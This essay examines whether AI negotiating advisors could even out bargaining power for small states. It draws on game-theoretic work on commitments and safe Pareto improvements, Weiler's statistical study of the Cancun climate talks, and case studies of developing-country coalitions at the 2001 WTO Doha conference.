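Perfect checking makes bluffs worthless, but this hurts bluffers only where the large state used to believe them. Honest states benefit only where the large state used to doubt their constraints, and there an honest state goes from no deal to a gain of 40.

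An imperfect check can hurt honest states. If three claims in four are true and the large state believes them all, every honest state gets its 80. With a check that is 80% accurate, one honest state in five looks like a bluffer, receives an offer its parliament will reject, and loses the deal. The large state still has reason to use the check, because its own average gain rises from 20 to 25. A check that is only 60% accurate changes nothing in either case, because the large state does just as well by ignoring it.

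The check also has to convince the party that makes the offer. A certificate from the small state's own AI advisor proves little, since the small state could have told the advisor what to say. Voting records, court rulings and published mandates are better evidence, because the large state's advisor can read them itself. There is less evidence to check when AI delegates speak for the parties. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes detecting lies by AI systems as still something of an open problem.

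### Which constraints weaker states have

Many of the constraints that weaker states claim are probably real, though nobody seems to have counted how many. A government that cannot collect more taxes isn't bluffing when it says it can't pay, and Schelling noted that such a government may receive help that a more capable one would not. The speaker for a coalition of forty states usually can't give up an agreed position without going back to the members. Schelling's example of this kind of constraint is a buyer's agent whose board of directors won't meet again for months.

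But a true constraint persuades an AI advisor only if it is on record. The US Senate's two-thirds rule is well documented, and senators' votes are public. A small parliament may publish its debates late or in a language that AI models handle badly, and the customary rights of fishing communities may not be written down. Hammond and colleagues also mention what economists call unravelling, where parties can prove favourable facts and so others assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. A state with a real but undocumented constraint would then look like a bluffer. A small delegation may find that one of the better uses of its own advisor is to put its evidence in order before the talks.

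Some weaker states have no such constraint to document. A government that controls its parliament can't plausibly blame parliament for its position, and one that depends on the other side's aid may not be believed when it threatens to walk away.

### The race to commit first

Suppose two parties have 100 points to divide, and each can lock in a demand for 80 before the talks begin. If only one does so, the other accepts the remaining 20, which is better than nothing. If both do, there is no deal. If neither does, they split the points equally.

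| | B locks in 80 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A locks in 80** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 80, B gets 20 |
| **A stays flexible** | A gets 20, B gets 80 | A gets 50, B gets 50 |

If A locks first and B sees it, B's best option is to accept 20. The first to lock gets 60 points more than the other, so both have a reason to hurry. But they risk both locking before either hears from the other. Schelling describes two bargainers whose binding offers cross in the post. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives a modern version in which two AI systems each lock in a demand for 60% before either can verify the other's move.

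If neither party can see the other's choice and both reason alike, each locks 60% of the time. At that rate, locking and staying flexible both bring 32 points on average. Both parties lock 36% of the time, which is why the average is so far below the 50 each would get if both stayed flexible.

A party's best alternative to a deal affects how much of this risk it can take. When no deal is worth 0, locking in a demand is worthwhile if the chance that the other side also locks is below 60%. If no deal is worth 15 to a large state, it can lock in its demand even when that chance is 85%. If no deal is worth -40 to a small state, it should lock only when the chance is below 33%. A large state that knows this can expect the small one to give way, which makes its own commitment even safer. An AI advisor can calculate these thresholds for either side but doesn't change them.

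In the race to commit first, AI advisors could prevent some collisions by noticing the other side's commitment within minutes, but they could cause others by drafting their own side's public ultimatum just as fast. Schelling also points out that a party known to be out of reach has an advantage, because no message can deter it. A delegation of three that plainly hasn't had time to read a rival's declaration can't be expected to yield to it, but the delegation loses this advantage once it has an AI advisor that reads everything.

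Hammond and colleagues warn that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives governments a reason to hand decisions to AI delegates. Their extreme example is the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership were incapacitated. An AI trade delegate that can't drop a mistaken demand poses the same kind of problem on a much smaller scale. An AI advisor is safer but makes commitments less credible, because a person still makes the decision and can back down.

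### Instructions that others can inspect

Dafoe and colleagues' paper is the main research agenda for cooperative AI, the study of how AI could help people, organisations and machines to cooperate. It proposes research on understanding other parties, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. Commitment needs its own research because better information can't solve every problem. Suppose two countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma over whether to cut emissions. If both cut, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 2. If only one cuts, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each country is better off not cutting whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 points even if they understand each other perfectly.

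A conditional commitment solves this problem. When one country can bind itself to cut emissions if and only if the other does, the other gets a payoff of 3 by cutting and 2 by refusing. Treaties already use this idea. The Paris Agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of global emissions, had joined.

AI delegates could make such conditions more exact, because other parties can in principle read a program's instructions. Suppose each country's delegate has the instruction "cut if the other delegate's instruction is identical to this one, and otherwise don't". Both delegates then cut, and each country gets 3. To avoid cutting, a country has to change its delegate's instruction, but then the other delegate won't cut either, and the first country gets at most 2. Neither country gains by changing its program, so the two programs form what the computer scientist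 Moshe Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

Comparing texts is fragile, since one different comma ends the cooperation. Researchers have therefore designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. But *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that mutual refusal remains an equilibrium, so reading each other's programs makes cooperation possible but not certain. Practical results have been mixed. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, in which analysing the code worked so badly that the top finishers ignored it. The paper instead has players write their strategies in ordinary prose, which a language model interprets.

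Prose instructions look much more like a diplomat's mandate, and the idea may be most useful to governments in that form for now. Reading an AI advisor's instructions would prove little, because the person it advises can disregard the advice. The closest equivalent for a human delegation is a published mandate that only a parliament can change.

### Making breakdown less costly

Letting each side inspect the other's instructions doesn't settle how to divide a surplus. In the demand game, each side could publish a program that cooperates only if that side gets 80% of the surplus, and the two would still fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) doesn't try to settle the division, but tries to reduce the damage when demands are incompatible.

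In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it. If both send troops, they go to war and each country loses 3. The countries' parliaments don't know how their commissions will play, but they can agree on new instructions. Each commission may send only its leader, not troops, and must treat a clash between the leaders as if it were a war. The commissions then face the same choices with the same apparent stakes, so they should choose as they would have before. Whenever they would have started a war, the result is instead a harmless standoff worth 1 to each country. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off however the original game would have gone.

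In the demand game, a fallback helps the parties only if their negotiators act as though it didn't exist. Suppose both parties agree that each will get 20 if they both lock in 80. If their negotiators still act as though they would get nothing in that case, each locks 60% of the time, as before, and the average result rises from 32 to 39.2. But if the negotiators take the fallback into account, locking carries no risk, so both lock every time and get 20, which is worse than the 32 they averaged without a fallback.

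A surrogate goal redirects threats toward something worthless. Suppose a small state fears that a rival will threaten to blockade its port. It builds an AI delegate that treats losing a worthless token as slightly worse than a blockade. The rival now does better to threaten the token, and the delegate concedes as much as it would have under threat of a blockade. If the talks fail and the rival carries out its threat, the port stays open. A human ambassador probably could not convince anyone of such an attachment, so the proposal seems to need AI delegates whose goals others can verify.

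According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposals like these do not change bargaining power, because each side makes the same demands as before. A weak delegation would therefore not get better terms when talks succeed. It would still benefit because failed talks would do less harm, and it would benefit more than its counterparty if failure hurts it more.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) found that the method applies to many more randomly generated games when the parties can pay each other. In one of their examples, a party that stands firm gets 5 and the one that gives way gets 1. If both give way, they get 3 each, and if both stand firm, they lose 9 each. The parties agree on a substitute game in which every payoff moves halfway towards 5. When one stands firm and the other gives way, they choose an outcome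 worth 8 in total, which they would never reach by default because one of them would have to concede everything. A payment then divides the 8 so that the whole gain goes to the party that gives way, which gets 3 instead of 1, while the one that stands firm still gets 5.

Parties may still refuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists the main worries, including that a counterparty will demand more once failure does less damage, as in the demand game, and that each side will insist on a different improvement. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, propose programs that renegotiate only when their original demands would have clashed. Each party prefers to take part under their assumptions, but one of these is that each can verify what the other's program would have done in different circumstances, and no foreign ministry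 can let a counterparty verify that about its staff.

It also matters who gets these abilities first. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the skills that make promises credible also make threats credible. They hope that gains in coercive skill will largely cancel out, as when two chess players both train, while gains in cooperative skill add up. This argument depends on both sides making those gains. If only rich delegations can make credible AI-backed threats, other delegations will have no matching gains to offset them.

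### Whether a sovereign state can bind itself

All these proposals rely on commitments being binding. A private buyer who loses a bet can be sued, but a sovereign state can repeal its own law, leave a treaty or replace its AI delegate, and often no court can stop it. The reliability of a state's published program therefore depends on the government that runs it.

One reply is that breaking a promise damages a state's reputation. Putnam's best evidence is the Bonn summit, where Germany and Japan promised economic stimulus and the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices. The agreement had no clauses about who would act first or what would happen if someone cheated. Germany and Japan carried out their parts more than six months before President Carter decided on oil prices, so his temptation to renege should have been strongest by then. Carter kept the promise anyway.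 However, these were rich countries that met regularly, and each government contained a faction that wanted the promised policy. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a strong state would keep an inconvenient promise to a weak one.

A deposit relies less on goodwill. In the earlier example, a bloc of three states could hold together only if the third state could credibly promise to pay its partners 12 and refuse any offer for itself. Suppose the third state deposits 21 points with an outside body. Its partners receive 12 if the bloc wins its concession, and it forfeits the other 9 if it defects. The large state would then have to pay at least 22 to win over any two members, which is as much as the concession would cost it, so it would gain nothing. An AI advisor could calculate the 9 points, but a poor state would find it harder to raise the deposit. The outside body must also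 be unwilling to make a private deal with the large state. Schelling's solution to a similar problem was an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

Careful treaty design can reduce what each side stands to lose. The parties can exchange concessions in small steps, so a state that cheats gains only one step's worth. They can also make each payment depend on a result that inspectors can confirm. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rest on this kind of commitment, which others can check afterward.

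None of this helps when a government sincerely promises something it can't deliver, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress failed to ratify the agreement. An AI advisor that can estimate how a legislature will vote could help the weaker side, for example by warning a small exporter not to make concessions in advance in return for a promise that will probably fail.

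## Statistical studies of who gets their way in UN climate talks

An AI advisor mainly adds to a delegation's negotiating capacity, so its value depends on how much capacity affects the outcome. Bargaining theory can't settle this, because its examples assume who knows what and who makes the offers. A few researchers have studied the question in the UN climate talks by comparing what many countries wanted from the same negotiation with what they got. One detailed comparison gives the equalising hypothesis little support. Countries with large economies came closer to getting what they wanted, but among otherwise similar countries, those with more delegates did no better.

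### Scoring success

Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, measured how close the Cancun Agreements, reached at a climate summit in Mexico in December 2010, came to each country's starting position. This measure is called preference attainment. In late 2009 and earlier in 2010, a research team interviewed delegates from 56 countries, one delegate from the EU and an adviser to the least developed countries, which Weiler treats as 58 countries. The interviewees gave their side's position on eight issues, such as emission targets, carbon markets and who should pay for what, mostly on scales from 0 to 100. Some skipped questions, so the data contain 382 of a possible 464 scores.

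On paying for adaptation to climate change, for example, 0 meant voluntary financing by the private sector and 100 meant mandatory payments of around $100 billion a year by industrialised countries. Weiler compared each position with the Cancun outcome as follows:

success = 100 × (1 − distance from position to outcome / largest possible distance from the outcome)

Suppose the outcome lies at 70. The largest possible distance is then 70, for a country that wanted 0. An island state that asked for 100 is 30 away, so it scores 100 × (1 − 30/70), or 57. A donor that asked for 50 is 20 away and scores 71. In the actual data, the United States scored 0 on this issue, the Netherlands scored 100 and the average was 46.

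A country may care about only one or two of the issues, so Weiler also calculated an overall score that weights each issue by its share of the statements the country and its main coalition made over two years of talks. The overall score is the square root of the weighted average of the squared scores. A country with 90 on adaptation finance and 30 on carbon markets would get 82 overall if 80% of its statements were about finance, and 48 if only 20% were. Squaring gives countries with uneven results a higher score than a plain average would. With equal weights, the same country would get 67 instead of 60.

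Overall scores ranged from 95 for New Zealand to 0 for Comoros and Georgia, although a Canadian delegate told the researchers that every party should be somewhere near the middle of the scale. Canada scored 35. Mexico, the host, was the only developing country in the top sixteen. Power did not guarantee success, since China scored 49 and the United States only 15. The seven members of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) in the data averaged 29, compared with an overall average of 47.

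A high score doesn't prove influence. New Zealand may have persuaded the others, or it may have wanted what they were going to agree on anyway. Weiler replies that a country is unlikely to be lucky on several issues at once. This is fair, but less convincing for a country with moderate positions on every issue. The overall scores also look unreliable for some countries. Georgia had the highest possible score on developing countries' emission targets but scored 0 overall, which can only happen if that issue had a weight of zero.

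### What went with success

Weiler used regression to estimate how the score changes when one factor changes and the others stay the same. The table gives the results of the first of seven versions of the regression, which treats each issue separately.

| Difference between two otherwise similar countries | Expected difference in score |
|---|---|
| Economy ten times larger | +9 |
| Largest instead of smallest economy in the data | +45 |
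| Highest instead of lowest vulnerability to climate change | +16 |
| 10 percentage points more of the world's emissions | −8 |
| Position 10 points further from the average position | −9 |
| Ten more delegates | +0.1 |

The published coefficient implies a gap of about 45 points between the smallest and largest economies, though Weiler describes it more cautiously as over 30. Either way, it is the largest effect in the table and is what one would expect if structural power matters. But this version of the analysis accounts for only 14% of the variation in scores on single issues, while the corresponding version for overall scores accounts for 56%.

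The result for vulnerability seems encouraging for small islands, and Weiler suggests that other countries find it hard to ignore those with most at stake. However, the vulnerability index covers more than the risk from rising seas. Germany scores 4.15 and China 3.85, both above the dataset's average of 3.36. The islands' own scores were low, and Weiler expects vulnerability to offset only part of a small state's lack of power.

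An extreme position was the most consistent predictor of failure. In every version of the analysis, a country whose position was 10 points further from the average scored 6 to 10 points lower. The United States was on average 53 points away from the other countries, compared with 21 for China and 13 for the EU. Weiler considers this one reason the United States did poorly.

Part of this effect may be arithmetic. If talks end near the middle of what everyone asked for, a country far from the average will also be far from the outcome, whatever its negotiators do. A tactic that works can even lower a country's score. Suppose a country would be happiest with 70. If it asks for 70 and the talks end at 53, it scores 68. If it moves the outcome to 60 by asking for 100 instead, it scores only 33, although 60 is closer to what it wanted. An AI advisor that aimed for high preference attainment would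 therefore tell its delegation to ask for less.

How much this matters depends on how often countries exaggerate their positions. Weiler acknowledges that stated positions may be strategic and that nobody can observe the underlying preferences. *A political economy of positions in climate change negotiations* argues that countries' positions reflect their economies, power and domestic politics more than strategy, which makes the scores somewhat easier to trust.

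The interviewees also rated how often their delegations used ten tactics. Three were soft, such as exchanging concessions or proposing solutions in the common interest, and seven were hard, such as making threats or ignoring others' demands. Neither kind had a clear effect in general. Soft tactics helped only on issues a country cared about a great deal, with more than about 70% of the weight in its statements. The average was 17%, so very few cases can qualify. Suggesting exchanges of concessions is one of the main things an AI advisor could do, so it is a little worrying that the benefit is so hard to find, though the data are negotiators' opinions of their own behaviour.

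### Why more delegates made no difference

Weiler measured negotiating capacity by the number of delegates each country sent to Cancun. Ten more delegates were associated with a success score 0.1 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.5 to +1.7. Delegation size predicted success only when Weiler left out GDP, presumably because size then stood in for wealth. Later authors sometimes report this finding in reverse. Martinez, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Delegation size and equity in climate negotiations*, write that size had no significant effect when GDP was omitted.

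Only one study found that ten extra delegates add nothing, and it could easily have missed a real effect. If the finding is right, it is hard to see why software that does some of those delegates' work would add much. Of the statistical results, this is probably the hardest to reconcile with the hope that AI advice will even out bargaining power.

GDP and delegation size have a correlation above 0.5. Rich countries also have more analysts in their ministries at home, who don't appear on any list of participants. Some of the advantage attributed to GDP in the regression may therefore come from the staff that rich countries can pay for. If so, holding GDP constant removes part of the effect that Weiler was looking for.

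The regression also assumes that the hundredth delegate helps as much as the sixth, whereas the case for AI advisors assumes that extra help matters most to those who have least. Weiler's data can hardly test this, because the smallest delegation had five people and an advisor should make the most difference to a team of two or three.

Countries also negotiate through coalitions, so a delegation's own size may be the wrong thing to count. Hungary averaged 12 government delegates per summit between 1995 and 2019, and Georgia averaged 9 (Klöck and Castro, 2022, *Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations*). But Hungary scored 83 overall in Weiler's ranking, and Georgia scored 0. Hungary negotiated as part of the EU, and several other EU members scored almost as well. Weiler accounted for the correlation between coalition partners' scores but did not measure each coalition's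 capability.

Finally, the study covers a single outcome, which Weiler describes as provisional. Some countries that lost may have received something elsewhere. Bolivia did badly in Cancun, but the UN General Assembly recognised clean water and sanitation as a human right, which Bolivia had long wanted, and Weiler treats this as compensation. Some losses were also smaller than they look. The United States preferred a mix of voluntary donations and market mechanisms, so developed countries' joint promise of $100 billion a year in climate finance was far from its stated position and lowered its score. But Weiler expected the United States to pay only a small part of the money.

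### What small delegations miss

*Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations* (Klöck, Baatz and Wendler, 2025) collects other researchers' observations of what happens inside small delegations, which scores like Weiler's don't measure. One researcher counted at least 17 meetings going on at once at the 2014 summit, not including closed ones. The final session of the 2019 summit overran by more than 40 hours, which small teams, unlike large ones, can't cover in shifts. Large teams also have a specialist for each major topic, while in a small team one person covers several and falls behind when the discussion becomes technical.

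Klöck and colleagues estimate that a delegation needs about 15 people to have someone in every relevant meeting, attend some side events, talk to the press and civil society, and get some sleep. They admit the number is somewhat arbitrary. In an older survey of AOSIS negotiators, 41% thought their country should send four or five delegates and 35% said six to ten. But other observers had seen delegations of around 17 struggle to keep up.

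Between 2015 and 2023, 31 parties averaged fewer than 15 delegates, and 105 sent 15 or fewer to at least one summit. About 70 countries had delegations that small at each summit from 2016 to 2019, but only 16 did in Dubai in 2023. Poverty alone doesn't explain small delegations, since size is correlated with population (rank correlation 0.52) as well as income (0.38). Some tiny states also send many more people than one would guess, such as Tuvalu, which has 11,000 inhabitants and averaged 26 delegates.

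A UN trust fund pays for two delegates from each eligible developing country, or three if it is a small island state or one of the least developed countries. Klöck and colleagues calculate that the fund would have to quadruple its support to pay for 12 delegates per country, which they consider very unlikely. They would rather combine some extra money with a shorter agenda, so that countries need fewer delegates.

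An AI advisor might also lower the figure of 15, though probably not by much, because most of the tasks behind it require a person to be present. Software can do a tired delegate's reading so the delegate can sleep or go to another meeting. It can also give a generalist enough background to follow a technical discussion, though perhaps not enough to win an argument with a specialist.

Klöck and colleagues cite earlier research showing that small states across the UN have more documents than they can process but lack the inside information that matters most. An AI advisor can process the documents, and some delegations already use tools for that. It can't report what a chair told two ministers privately unless one of them tells the delegation. If every delegation can process every document, inside information will account for more of the difference between them. A delegation with fifty people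 in the corridors can also give its advisor far more notes than a delegation of three can, so in this respect the same software would be more useful to the larger team.

### Who the delegates are

Delegation size has become a worse measure of negotiating capacity as summits have grown. Uganda registered 627 delegates at COP31 and the UK 255, according to Carbon Brief, but few people would conclude that Uganda had more than twice the UK's negotiating capacity. ecbi's *COP Delegation Size* reports that delegations with a president or prime minister are on average over 50% larger than those without one.

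If delegation size is a noisy measure of capacity, a regression like Weiler's will tend to understate the effect of capacity. A better test would need data on who the delegates are and what they can do.

Klöck and Castro studied the participant lists of 54 UN climate meetings for 112 countries with at most 11 million inhabitants. They found that small delegations are often more capable than their size suggests. The most experienced negotiators, who had attended almost every meeting since 1995, belonged to teams of only a handful of people. Among developing countries, the smallest delegations to the yearly summits had the largest share of members who had been at the previous meeting. Small island states and the least developed countries relied most on outside experts, especially when they sent around ten officials. These patterns are rough, and the smallest teams vary a lot. Klöck and Castro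 did not test whether experience or outside expertise led to better outcomes.

When one of a small team's two experienced negotiators retires, the country may lose half of its knowledge of past talks. An AI advisor with access to old notes, drafts and instructions could preserve some of what was written down. It would not increase attendance, however. On average, 27 of the 112 small countries had no delegate at the interim meetings, where officials do much of the technical work between summits.

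Newer data may eventually give a clearer answer. *Who sits at the table?*, by Tarlea, Castro and Michaelowa, describes a database of every participant at 58 meetings since 1995, which lets researchers follow people over time and separate negotiators from the entourage. In *Who participates in UN Climate Negotiations?*, Tarlea, Castro and colleagues combine speeches, written submissions, leadership roles and press briefings into an index of how active each country is. They expect larger delegations to be more active, and experienced negotiators to make up for small numbers. The index measures activity, not influence, but a measure like this could show whether small delegations speak up more once they have AI advisors.

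The recent growth of poor countries' delegations offers another possible test of whether capacity matters. From 2000 to 2009, the richest group of countries sent the largest delegations on average, and each poorer group sent smaller ones. Martinez and colleagues found that in Paris in 2015, low-income and lower-middle-income countries had the largest delegations on average. Sub-Saharan African delegations grew by around 320% compared with the years before Paris, while those of other regions grew by 118%. Martinez and colleagues call this a natural experiment. If poor countries came closer to their goals afterwards, without becoming much richer or changing their demands, that would suggest capacity matters after all. The test is imperfect, because NGO staff on government badges may account for some of the growth, and the subjects of the negotiations also changed.

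### When extreme demands pay

Weiler would advise a small state to stay close to the average position. Genovese (2013), writing on a London School of Economics blog, reaches a different conclusion for some small states. Genovese collected national positions on more than 30 issues from official documents covering the 2001 to 2011 summits. Poor countries with moderate preferences did best by joining the larger group, but vulnerable countries that cared strongly about a particular issue did better by taking an extreme position and pulling the outcome towards it.

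The two findings may be compatible. Weiler estimated one average effect of extreme positions for all countries and did not test whether the effect differs for vulnerable states with a lot at stake. Extreme positions could be harmful on average and still help a few states. The evidence also differs. Weiler relied on interviews about one round of talks, while *States' Interests at the Climate Change Negotiations* (Genovese 2013) describes a dataset covering more than 90 countries in 2001–04 and 2008–11. Documents written for publication may contain more posturing than private interviews, though delegates can posture in interviews too.

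To recommend a position, an AI advisor would therefore need to know where a country stands relative to the others and also judge whether other governments will see an extreme demand as a matter of survival or as a bargaining trick. Genovese gives the example of the 2013 summit in Warsaw, held just after Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines. The Filipino delegate Yeb Sano went on hunger strike during the talks and became one of the main initiators of an agreement on the Green Climate Fund, which finances projects in developing countries. An AI advisor might have proposed the same demand, but other delegations responded to Sano's hunger strike.

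### Borrowed power

Genovese (2020), in *Weak States at Global Climate Negotiations*, argues that weak states gain influence when strong states grant them moral authority, not merely by sharing a concern about climate change. Their vulnerability resonates with debates about global justice inside strong states, and those debates push leaders there to make some concessions. This is another two-level game, but here weak states benefit from the other side's domestic politics rather than their own.

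On this account, part of a small state's leverage depends on sympathy in other countries, which can be withdrawn. An AI advisor could help a delegation find the governments whose voters are most likely to respond, and the arguments that have worked on them before. But it can't create that sympathy, and it is of little help when a strong state stops listening. The United States, for example, sent no delegation to either of the last two summits.

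AOSIS is the best-known case of small states doing well with little power of their own. Betzold's *Borrowing power to influence international negotiations* (2010) describes how the alliance tried to influence the climate talks between 1990 and 1997 by borrowing power. The islands' reliance on outside advisers, whom NGOs and think tanks often provide to AOSIS as a group, fits this description. So does their role as what the Associated Press' *With heightened stakes, the world's small islands demand 'more action'* (2026) calls a conscience for larger polluters. The alliance's chair, Ilana Seid of Palau, told the agency that individual islands have little leverage but can speak "pretty loudly and pretty strongly" together.

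AI advice would make outside expertise cheaper, and it might let an island state depend less on foreign consultants with their own agendas. But the software would not replace the contacts and gossip from other delegations that a good consultant also brings.

Negotiating as a coalition also has drawbacks. Klöck and colleagues point out that a coalition's position is a compromise that may be far from what a given member wants, and that members with more staff have more say in writing it. An island with two delegates may therefore have to negotiate hard within AOSIS before the alliance negotiates with anyone else. An AI advisor might be more useful there than in the main talks, because the gaps in wealth between members are smaller, so a well-prepared argument has a better chance of changing the text.

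## Case studies of developing-country coalitions at the WTO

Small states have more bargaining power when they negotiate together, so stronger parties have a reason to divide them. Two coalitions of developing countries came under this pressure at the WTO ministerial conference in Doha, Qatar, in November 2001. One sought easier access to medicines. It held together and won a declaration that few people had expected. The other, the Like Minded Group, sought changes to a long list of trade rules, but it fell apart and gained little. India, Pakistan, Zimbabwe and several other countries belonged to both coalitions and faced the same opponents in the same week, so their negotiating capacity alone can't explain why the results differed.

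### The medicines coalition

The WTO's TRIPS agreement of 1994 obliges members to protect patents, including those on drugs. It also lets a government issue a compulsory licence, which allows a local firm to make a patented drug without the patent holder's permission if it pays the holder. By 2001 many developing countries felt unable to use this exception. Third World Network attributes this to rich members' narrow readings of the rules and to pressure such as a US complaint against Brazil at the WTO and a lawsuit by drug companies against the South African government.

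The WTO's African members raised the matter early that year. Other developing countries joined them, and the bloc grew to more than 80 members, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *WTO Declaration on TRIPS and Health*. These countries lacked the power to rewrite the agreement, as *Patents and pills, power and procedure* points out, so they allied themselves with public health activists and instead asked ministers to declare that nothing in TRIPS stops a government from protecting public health.

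In *Reframing the issue*, Odell and Sell (2006) argue that a weak coalition can improve its result by changing the reference point others use to judge a proposal. A compulsory licence looks like a loss to people who think first of the inventor's property, while people who think first of a patient with AIDS ask why the patent should stand in the way of treatment.

Much of this reframing happened outside the talks. Forman (2008) argues in *"Rights" and wrongs* that the South African lawsuit and the public anger about it transformed the world's approach to AIDS treatment in Africa. The companies dropped the case in April 2001. That autumn, someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and US officials talked of overriding the patent on Cipro, an antibiotic that treats it. Critics accused the United States of a double standard, as SECTION27's *The Promise of Doha* recounts.

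The United States tried to separate the coalition's poorest members from the rest. It offered to give the least developed countries until 2016 to start protecting drug patents, and it offered sub-Saharan African countries a temporary promise not to bring WTO disputes over AIDS drugs. India and Brazil, which had large generic drug industries, would have gained nothing from either offer. The coalition held together, and the final declaration included the extension to 2016 anyway.

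One reason may be that the members needed one another. Permission to ignore a patent is of little use to a country without a drug factory, because it has to import the drugs from somewhere like India, which had to start granting drug patents in 2005. An African state that took the American offer and let the rest of the declaration fail might have had nobody to buy from.

The ministers agreed that TRIPS "can and should be interpreted" in a way that supports members' right to protect public health. Activists complained that opposition from rich countries had kept the coalition from getting the legally binding language it wanted.

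Better analysis of the United States' position would have helped the coalition somewhat. The previous ministerial conference, in Seattle, had collapsed, and the United States wanted Doha to launch a new round of trade talks. An AI advisor that could estimate how much Washington would concede to avoid a second failure might have helped the coalition decide how hard to push. The United States had already identified where the members' interests diverged, but its offer still failed. An AI advisor might have helped it see that the poorest members needed affordable drugs more than legal permission, and a generous offer of cheap supplies might have worked.

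### The Like Minded Group

The Like Minded Group formed in 1996, according to Patel (2007). Its members included India, Pakistan, Egypt, Malaysia, Tanzania and the Dominican Republic. They wanted to correct what they saw as imbalances in the 1994 trade agreements and to keep new subjects, such as investment rules, out of the WTO.

*The strict distributive strategy for a bargaining coalition* (Narlikar and Odell, 2006) follows the Like Minded Group from 1998 to the Doha ministerial conference in 2001. The group made detailed proposals that would have shifted value from rich countries to poor ones, and it refused the rich countries any gain until they met its demands.

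By the time of the Doha conference, many members had their own interests to protect. The EU gave trade preferences to a large group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, including Tanzania and Zimbabwe, and needed the WTO's permission to continue, which ministers granted at the conference. They also gave small exporters such as Honduras and the Dominican Republic a way to subsidise exports for longer. Pakistan had just become an American ally in the war in Afghanistan. India held out almost alone at the end, and the conference overran by a day.

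It is hard to prove that any one of these benefits secured a country's consent. *Power Politics in the WTO* (2003), an advocacy report by Focus on the Global South, alleges that a few developing countries with some influence usually receive minor rewards for complying, while most receive nothing and give in because they fear the consequences of refusing.

Narlikar and Odell conclude that the group suffered a major loss and made relatively small gains, especially on its leading issue, although it helped delay another serious loss. They also credit it with a great deal of organised professional work in Geneva, so it did not lack technical analysis.

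An AI advisor would have been more useful for examining the group's own members. It could have warned India months ahead which partners would probably leave and what would tempt them. The group could then have decided which demands to drop while it still had something to trade. An advisor would have added little for those trying to split the group, because they already knew what its members needed. For example, the EU's request for WTO permission to continue its preferences had been pending since 2000.

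### What two cases can show

Ismail, a former South African trade negotiator, summarises Amrita Narlikar's conditions for a coalition to stay together. Its larger members should compensate the smaller ones, for instance with access to their markets. The coalition should also show that it is willing to negotiate, because one that only stands firm wins fewer concessions and loses more members.

The medicines coalition accepted weaker wording than it had asked for, which fits the second condition. It also had something like an internal deal, because countries with drug factories and countries with patients wanted the same text. To hold the Like Minded Group together, India would have had to offer Tanzania or Honduras something worth more than European trade preferences or permission to subsidise exports, and it is hard to see what that could have been. Rich countries can usually offer more than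 a coalition's own leaders can, so even leaders who calculate perfectly what their members need may only learn that they can't provide it.

Abbott (2002), in *The Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*, attributes much of the medicines result to the members forming a coalition and keeping it together. But the subject probably made that easier. Voters everywhere could understand a dispute about AIDS drugs, whereas the Like Minded Group had a list of technical grievances. Because the two cases differ in both strategy and subject, comparing them can't show which mattered more.

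Case studies also tend to cover unusual events. Odell and Sell, for example, chose the medicines talks partly because the outcome was puzzling. Researchers use case studies because they have few alternatives. In the *Introduction* to the book that contains both studies, Odell explains that outsiders can hardly ever observe these talks and that no quantitative data exist on negotiating strategies. Gains are "almost impossible to measure precisely", so the book's chapters compare each outcome qualitatively with the situation before the talks. A case study can show how one bloc broke up, but not how often blocs with the same strategy do.

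The result of the comparison also depends on its date. The Doha declaration left open how countries without drug factories could import medicines made under a compulsory licence. MSF's *Whose interests does World Trade Organization serve* reports that in December 2002 the United States refused a plan for this that other members accepted. Members did not reach a deal until August 2003. The Quaker United Nations Office's *Asymmetric Risks in TRIPS* calls both negotiations "ugly" but finds that developing countries became better at coordinating their positions.

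India and South Africa could make the same health argument in 2020, when they proposed waiving patents and other protections for COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and tests. According to Devex's *Can the WTO meeting finally deliver a TRIPS deal*, more than 100 countries supported the proposal, but a few opponents stalled it under the consensus rule. Framing an issue well therefore doesn't reliably overcome determined opposition.

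The Like Minded Group looks less like a failure in hindsight. At India's insistence, ministers at Doha postponed talks on investment, competition policy and government procurement, and WTO members dropped all three from the round in 2004. Mehta (2002) had already argued in *Coalitions in Trade Have Their Own Algebra* that alliances with other developing countries got India a far better result at Doha than it could have had otherwise.

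### Coalitions of the poorest members

India and Brazil led or supported many of these efforts, but most WTO members are much smaller. *Developing Country Coalitions in the WTO* (Deere Birkbeck and Harbourd, 2011) draws on earlier research and interviews with negotiators and WTO officials to examine what helps the weakest members. Many interviewees thought coalitions formed around a single issue were the most effective, because their members find it easier to agree.

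Coalitions of the poorest members did better at getting a subject onto the agenda than at securing a final result. The group of least developed countries decides by consensus, so its representative may have to consult every member when the other side makes a new offer. There is rarely time for this in the last days of a conference. Deere Birkbeck and Harbourd recommend that coalitions agree on several fallback positions in advance. Diplomats from rich countries told them that coalitions seldom did so, and that it was often unclear whom to contact.

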